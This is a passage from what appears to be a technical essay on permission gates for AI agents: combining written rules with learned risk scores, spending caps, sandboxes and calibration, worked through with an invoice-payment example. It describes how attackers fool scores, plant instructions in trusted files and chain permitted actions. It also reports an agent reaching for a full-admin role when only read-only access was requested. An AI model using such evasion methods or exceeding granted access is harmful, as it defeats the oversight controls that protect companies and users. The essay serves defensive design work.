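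Anthropic chose the customers Vorwerck describes, and even they keep some strict limits. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid the most dangerous commands outright. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto goes back to checking each call by hand when working on live infrastructure.

These figures show what companies may gain by replacing frequent prompts with a model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic compares its model with carefully scoped rules and a well-designed sandbox. That comparison would be a fairer test of what an agent loses without learned judgment.

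### Judgments that resist rules

Suppose a developer tells an agent to "clean up my branches", meaning separate lines of work on a project. The agent could delete old branches only from the developer's computer, or also from the shared server, where colleagues may still need them. A rule that forbids remote deletion blocks a developer who wanted it, and a rule that allows it may let the agent destroy someone else's work. A rule that always asks brings back the approval prompts. No database records what the developer meant, but a model can estimate it from the wording, the rest of the conversation and the names of the branches.

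WorkOS argues that other judgments seem to need a model only because the gate lacks a fact, such as whether a repository is public or whether a command would destroy unsaved work. Once software looks up such facts, a written rule can use them.

One incident at Anthropic falls between these cases. Someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A rule could compare that role's permissions with those requested, but only after someone had translated the request into a list of permissions.

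Models also make many mistakes when they judge consent, as the AmPermBench tests showed. If a model can't tell authorised actions from unauthorised ones, the agent loses little when the gate excludes the model's judgment and leaves the decision to the user.

### Recovering tasks without a score

The developer could say at the start which branches to delete and whether to delete them from the server too. The gate can then enforce the answer as a rule, as RATION does with email recipients. Answering one question per task is much less tiring than answering one per action, but someone has to realise in advance that the question matters. A sandbox can instead postpone the decision by letting the agent delete branches in a copy of the project. The developer then approves a single list of deletions before anything changes on the server.

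Rules written for a particular environment can also be less disruptive than general ones. *LivePI* (2026) tested an agent that could reach email accounts, private information, firewall controls and cryptocurrency wallets. None of the team's attacks succeeded after it added seven rules for these risks to a set of standard policies. However, the team already knew the attacks when it wrote the rules. The defence caused little disruption on 123 ordinary tasks, but these came from a separate benchmark, where the rules may seldom have applied.

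Garby and colleagues recover some tasks by allowing planned exceptions. Their agent tracks untrusted data much as CaMeL does, but its planning model can "endorse" a specific piece of data for a specific use. If the user asks the agent to pay the bill in a file, the plan can endorse that file's contents before the agent opens it. The exception appears in the plan, so a person can audit it.

With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policy checks on. In tests with two other models, removing endorsement lowered utility by 10 and 12.5 percentage points. The tests used only 16 different tasks, so these figures are imprecise.

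Across all three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to pay the amount listed in a file, and the attacker had changed the file. A rule about where data comes from can't distinguish that payment from the one the user wanted, because both amounts come from the file the user told the agent to trust.

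## How can rules and scores be combined so that errors stay bounded?

A learned score might flag an altered bill in a trusted file because the amount is four times the usual one. With a restrict-only gate, a company can use that warning without letting the score release any money.

Let R be the set of actions that the rules allow, and F the set of actions that the score flags. The gate permits

P = R \ F

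meaning everything in R that isn't also in F. P is therefore a subset of R whatever F contains. An attacker who controls the score completely can do no better than to empty F. That leaves P = R, the same permissions the agent would have had without a score.

The argument also covers gates that can ask a person. Such a gate can rank the outcomes "allow", "ask" and "block" from loosest to strictest, then take the stricter of the rule's outcome and the score's. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software for running agents in which add-on checks can refuse an action or turn an approval into a request for confirmation. The software refuses certain dangerous actions before it consults the ordinary rules, so a broad permission can't override those refusals.

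AWS lets a single AgentCore rule combine a learned content score with other conditions. A score in a forbid rule can only take permissions away, but a low score in a permit rule would help allow the action, so an auditor has to check which kind of rule contains the score.

The guarantee depends on how much R allows. If the rules allow any shell command, keeping P inside R achieves little. People may also loosen the rules because they trust the score to catch mistakes, and an attacker who fools the score can then take any action the looser rules added.

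### Limits on totals

Harmless-looking actions can add up to something the user never authorised. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may read a database and send email. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they let the agent leak the database. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) points out that an attacker who combines permitted actions in this way doesn't need to defeat any check on a single action. The rules that define R therefore have to limit totals and sequences of actions as well as individual ones.

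Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves which limits a gate can enforce perfectly if it must decide before an irreversible action and must never interfere with a compliant run. They are the policies for which a violation always happens at some definite step, provided that the gate has the facts and the memory to recognise that step. A daily cap qualifies. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and allows a payment of v only if

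amount already paid today + v ≤ cap

A rule that every payment must eventually receive a confirmation doesn't qualify. The gate has to decide on the payment before anyone knows whether the confirmation will come, and it can't take the money back afterwards. The company can instead require the confirmation before the payment.

A cap per recipient doesn't limit an attacker who uses many recipients, so the company also needs one shared cap on total payments, including those made by helper agents. In *AgentCap* (2026), an agent that delegates a task can't pass on a larger budget or a longer-lasting permission than it has. But if ten helpers each received a separate $5,000 allowance, they could still spend $50,000 between them.

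### When a block does the damage

Keeping P inside R limits what the gate lets through, but not the harm it can cause by blocking an action. Willison reports that in a few of Rehberger's test runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to end it, but auto mode blocked the cleanup.

Fixed rules can block repairs too. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, lets administrators add checks on requests to change the system. Its *Admission Webhook Good Practices* gives the example of a check that accepts new programs only if they carry a certain label. The program that performs the check lacks that label. When the computer it runs on starts to fail, Kubernetes tries to start a new copy on another computer, but the check rejects the copy because it lacks the label too.

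Blocks also change what an agent does next. Ray ran an agent on 389 attacked tasks without a gate and with each of two gates, each based on a small language model. The table counts the tasks in which the attack succeeded only with the gate or only without it.

| | Only without the gate | Only with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter gate | 34 | 5 |
| More lenient gate | 29 | 22 |

A score that can only add restrictions never expands what the rules allow, but it can still make a particular run worse, because a blocked agent may look for another route and encounter the attack there. Unless the agent behaves identically on every run, chance explains some of these cases.

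In a larger test, the stricter gate reduced successful attacks from 45 in 949 runs to four. It also blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%.

Attackers can cause false blocks deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images so that guard models classified them as unsafe up to 84% of the time, although this required full access to the models. A dishonest supplier might try to get a rival's payments delayed by the invoice agent. Frequent false blocks may also lead the company to switch off the score.

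A company can reduce this harm by having the score send doubtful actions to a person instead of blocking them. It can also protect a short list of emergency actions, S, which the rules allow and the score may not stop:

P = (R \ F) ∪ S, where S is a subset of R

P still stays inside R. For the invoice agent, S might include cancelling a payment that hasn't left the bank and giving up the agent's own access to the account. It shouldn't include a broad category such as "cleaning up", because deleting a file can be a repair or an attack, depending on the file. Kubernetes similarly recommends that checks exempt their own components and the operations the system uses to recover from failures.

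### When can a company let a score grant permission?

A restrict-only gate never removes an approval step, so it saves the clerk no work. A granting gate can. Let E be the set of actions that would normally need approval but that a low score may release. If s(a) is the score of action a and θ is the threshold, the gate permits

P = R ∪ {a in E : s(a) < θ}

An attacker who can always get a low score gains all of E, so the worst case is R ∪ E. A granting gate therefore has bounded errors too, provided that written rules define E and the score can't enlarge it. The hard denies in Claude Code's auto mode don't provide such a bound, because a model decides when they apply. The company should choose E assuming that someone will eventually get a low score for an action that should have scored high.

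Reversible actions are the easiest to include. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026) recommends setting an agent's authority separately for each kind of action, according to how much harm a mistake would do and whether someone can undo it. For example, an agent that removes phishing emails may safely read every mailbox, but one wrong deletion could permanently destroy a legitimate message. Reversibility also has a time limit. If the company keeps deleted emails for 30 days and nobody notices the mistake for 60, the message can't be recovered.

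If the company can't undo an action, it can cap the size and number of such actions. Payments need both caps, because many small payments can add up to a large loss even if each is under the limit. A sandbox can limit the damage from commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommends isolated environments because the classifier may still allow some risky actions.

Claude Code now combines rules with a classifier to limit how much access each approval gives. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* page, sandboxed commands have no network access by default. The agent lists the websites or servers that a command needs, and the classifier reviews the list along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox allows access only to those addresses, and only for that command. A command approved by mistake can still leak anything it can read, so the sandbox shouldn't contain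 passwords.

The company also needs to know how often the score errs. One method, conformal calibration, sets the threshold using known dangerous actions and guarantees a maximum average miss rate, as long as future dangerous actions resemble the known ones. With n examples, the method can't guarantee a rate below

1 / (n + 1)

A guarantee of 1% therefore requires at least 99 examples. Ray tried the method with 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of them attacks, using about half for calibration each time. With only 17 or 18 attacks to calibrate on, a guarantee of 5% was impossible, and the method blocked everything for every model. With a 10% target, the model Ray examined most closely missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions.

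The guarantee doesn't carry over to an attacker. Suppose calibration keeps the chance of any miss during a run of H actions to δ. If an attacker can raise the miss rate for each action by up to η, the limit becomes

δ + Hη

For δ = 5%, H = 20 and η = 2 percentage points, the limit is 45%. In Ray's tests, one small change to the text the models saw raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of 11 models. With η that large, the limit for a 20-action run exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Measured error rates can therefore justify using a score to guard against accidents, but the company still needs caps or a sandbox against attackers.

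Finally, the score should automatically lose its power when its record worsens, as payment providers lose the EU's exemption from strong authentication when fraud rises. Zeltser describes an email agent that loses autonomy after removing two legitimate messages in a quarter. Each grant of autonomy also has an expiry date, and a significant change to the agent's model reopens the decision, because the agent earned its autonomy with the previous model. Such mechanisms are rare in research. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works, found that only 72 dealt with authority, and almost none offered a way to revoke permissions while the agent was running.

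### Missing scores and trial runs

A score may be missing, for example because the model timed out or returned something unreadable. A missing score should never add permissions, so a granting gate should treat it as a high score and send the action to a person.

It is harder to decide what a restrict-only gate should do when the scoring service fails. If the rules decide alone, P stays inside R, but an attacker who can knock out the service can remove its protection. If the gate blocks everything, an outage stops all work. Claude Code blocks actions that get no verdict, and it can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without one. Kubernetes also rejects a request by default when a check fails to complete. But for checks that modify requests, its documentation recommends letting the request continue and having a separate check verify the final result.

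Falling back to a person works only if someone is there. Recent versions of Claude Code start unattended runs in manual mode by default. Anthropic says that any call needing approval is then denied unless the developer has arranged for a rule or program to approve it. Kaptein and colleagues warn that even when people are available, an agent may break a policy before it reaches the approval step.

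A trial run can show how many requests a new gate would send to people. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains how to run one rule in trial mode while the others stay in force. AgentCore logs the rule's scores and counts the requests whose outcome it would have changed. The administrator collects this data for days or weeks, has someone label a sample of requests that received high, low and middling scores, and uses the labels to choose a threshold. The administrator can later return the rule to trial mode without deleting it.

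AWS treats a long run of zero changed outcomes in a trial as a sign that enforcing the rule won't block current traffic, but the same result may mean that the rule never catches anything. A trial also can't show how the agent would respond to a block, because it blocks nothing. Ray recommends running the same tasks with the gate on and off, which would reveal attacks that succeed only when the gate is on.

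### Fixed limits over a learned policy

Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, apply fixed limits to a learned policy that chooses which tools an agent gets. Their system, AgentWarden, sorts the user's request into one of six types, such as summarising a document or sending an email. The policy then selects from 17 tools. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different choices and learns from rewards. Completed tasks raise the reward, unused tools lower it, and dangerous calls lower it more.

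Written limits apply after the policy has chosen. AgentWarden offers the tool for running shell commands only at a trust level of at least 4 out of 5, and it never offers the tools for starting other agents. The agent therefore never gets a tool that these limits forbid, however badly the policy has learned.

In production testing, both saved versions of the learned policy offered only a tool for searching the agent's memory, whatever the task. Sidik and Rokach attribute this to training in a simulation that rewarded the policy for offering few tools. AgentWarden detects such a collapse and switches to a written list of tools for each type of task. If it can't classify a request with enough confidence, which happened in about 12% of sessions, the agent gets only tools for reading and searching.

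This failure was easy to detect because the policy gave the same answer every time. A policy that began offering one more dangerous tool than it should might look normal, and then only the fixed limits would contain the mistake.

The written lists also accounted for most of the reduction in tools. Across 100 test tasks, agents had an average of 13 tools without AgentWarden, 5.8 with the written lists and 4.5 with the learned policy. A second learned component that reviews individual calls blocked about 22 harmless attempts to write files. Its training set had only 273 examples, 95% of them labelled "block".

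AgentWarden barely helped against prompt injection on AgentDojo, where it reduced the attack success rate from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that the planted instructions arrive in tool results, while AgentWarden controls tool calls. But most AgentDojo attacks succeed only if the agent then makes a harmful call, so a more important reason is probably that the attacks used tools the agent needed for its task. An agent that pays bills must have the payment tool, and a list of allowed tools can't distinguish a good payment from a bad one. Limits on the amount and recipient can at least contain the loss.

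### What could the invoice company lose?

Suppose the invoice company makes 800 payments a month of between $500 and $2,000, and a clerk reviews each one at a cost of $3. It considers letting a low score release them instead. One payment in 1,000 is bad, and the score misses 20% of the bad ones. Since no payment exceeds $2,000, the expected monthly loss is at most

800 × 0.001 × 0.2 × $2,000 = $320

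Reviewing all 800 payments costs $2,400. If the score also flags 1% of the honest payments, the clerk still reviews about eight of them, for $24. The company would save about $2,050 a month even if the clerk would have caught every bad payment.

The saving comes mainly from the low base rate of fraud, rather than from the score. If the company paid all 800 invoices without any check, it would lose at most $1,600 a month, which is also less than the cost of review. But the base rate can rise, because thieves who learn that the company pays such invoices automatically have a reason to send more.

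Now assume that an attacker has found a kind of invoice that always passes. With a cap of $5,000 a day and three days to detection, the loss is at most

$5,000 × 3 = $15,000

The company has to choose which payments count towards the cap. At an average of $1,250 each, the 800 payments come to $1 million a month, or about $48,000 per working day. A $5,000 daily cap on all of them would send about nine-tenths of the money back to the clerk for review. The company could count only automatic payments to bank accounts it has never paid before, since a thief usually needs one. If 60 of the 800 payments go to new accounts, they come to about $3,600 per working day, and the clerk reviews any that would take the day's total over the cap. The company would need a separate limit to guard against a dishonest supplier it already pays.

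The maximum loss also depends on when the cap resets. If it resets at midnight and detection takes 72 hours, an attack that starts in the evening can use four days' allowances and take $20,000. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period limits the loss to $15,000.

The company must choose whether to base its decision on the expected loss of $320 or the worst-case loss of $15,000. Kaptein and colleagues describe the goal of governance as completing as much work as possible while keeping the expected cost of violations within acceptable bounds. An expected-cost limit suits accidents, because they aren't designed to exploit the score's weaknesses. But an attacker can change the base rate and miss rate behind the $320, while the $15,000 depends only on the cap and the time to detection.

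The company should therefore decide how much power to give the score based on the $15,000 it could lose. If it can't afford that loss, it should lower the cap, even if the average looks good. It can then use the expected loss to decide whether the remaining automatic payments are worthwhile. One successful attack about every seven months would cancel the saving, and the company can't tell from its past records whether attacks will be rarer than that, because a clerk was checking every invoice at the time.

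A vendor that sells the same gate to 1,000 such companies has even more reason to consider the worst case. One method of evading the score could work against all of them in the same three days and cause a total loss of $15 million.

The company also needs a way to notice if the score gets worse. It can expect about ten bad payments a year, which is too few to measure a miss rate. But it could test the score with 50 fake invoices a month and withdraw the score's power if 16 or more pass. At the assumed miss rate of 20%, ten would pass on average, and the company would withdraw the power needlessly in about 3% of months. If the miss rate rose to 40%, the company would notice within a month about 90% of the time. The cap has to stay in place even if the score does well, because the fake invoices test only the kinds of fraud that someone thought to include.

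After a withdrawal, all 800 payments go back to the clerk. If each review takes six minutes, the company must be able to find 80 hours of staff time a month at short notice.

The same reasoning gives different roles to scores for other kinds of action.

| Kind of action | Most that a score should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Editing copies of files in a sandbox | Be recorded | The sandbox already contains mistakes, so blocking would mostly slow the work |
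| Contacting a named website from a sandbox with no secrets in it | Grant permission | Each approval covers one command, and there is little to leak |
| Paying up to $2,000 against a matching order | Serve as one condition in a written rule | Caps limit the loss even if the score is always wrong |
| Paying more than $2,000, or changing a supplier's bank details | Block or escalate | One mistake can be expensive, and a changed account can misdirect every later payment |
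| Sending confidential data to an outsider | Block or escalate | Nobody can reliably take the data back, and one message may do all the harm |
| Deleting live data | Block or escalate | Recovery may be slow or impossible |
| Refusing someone a loan | Be shown to a human | The applicant may have a legal right to an explanation and to human intervention |
| Changing the gate's own rules or caps | Be recorded, while a rule forbids the agent to do it | One mistaken approval could remove every other limit |
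| Cancelling an unsent payment or shutting the agent down | Be recorded | A false block would let the harm continue |
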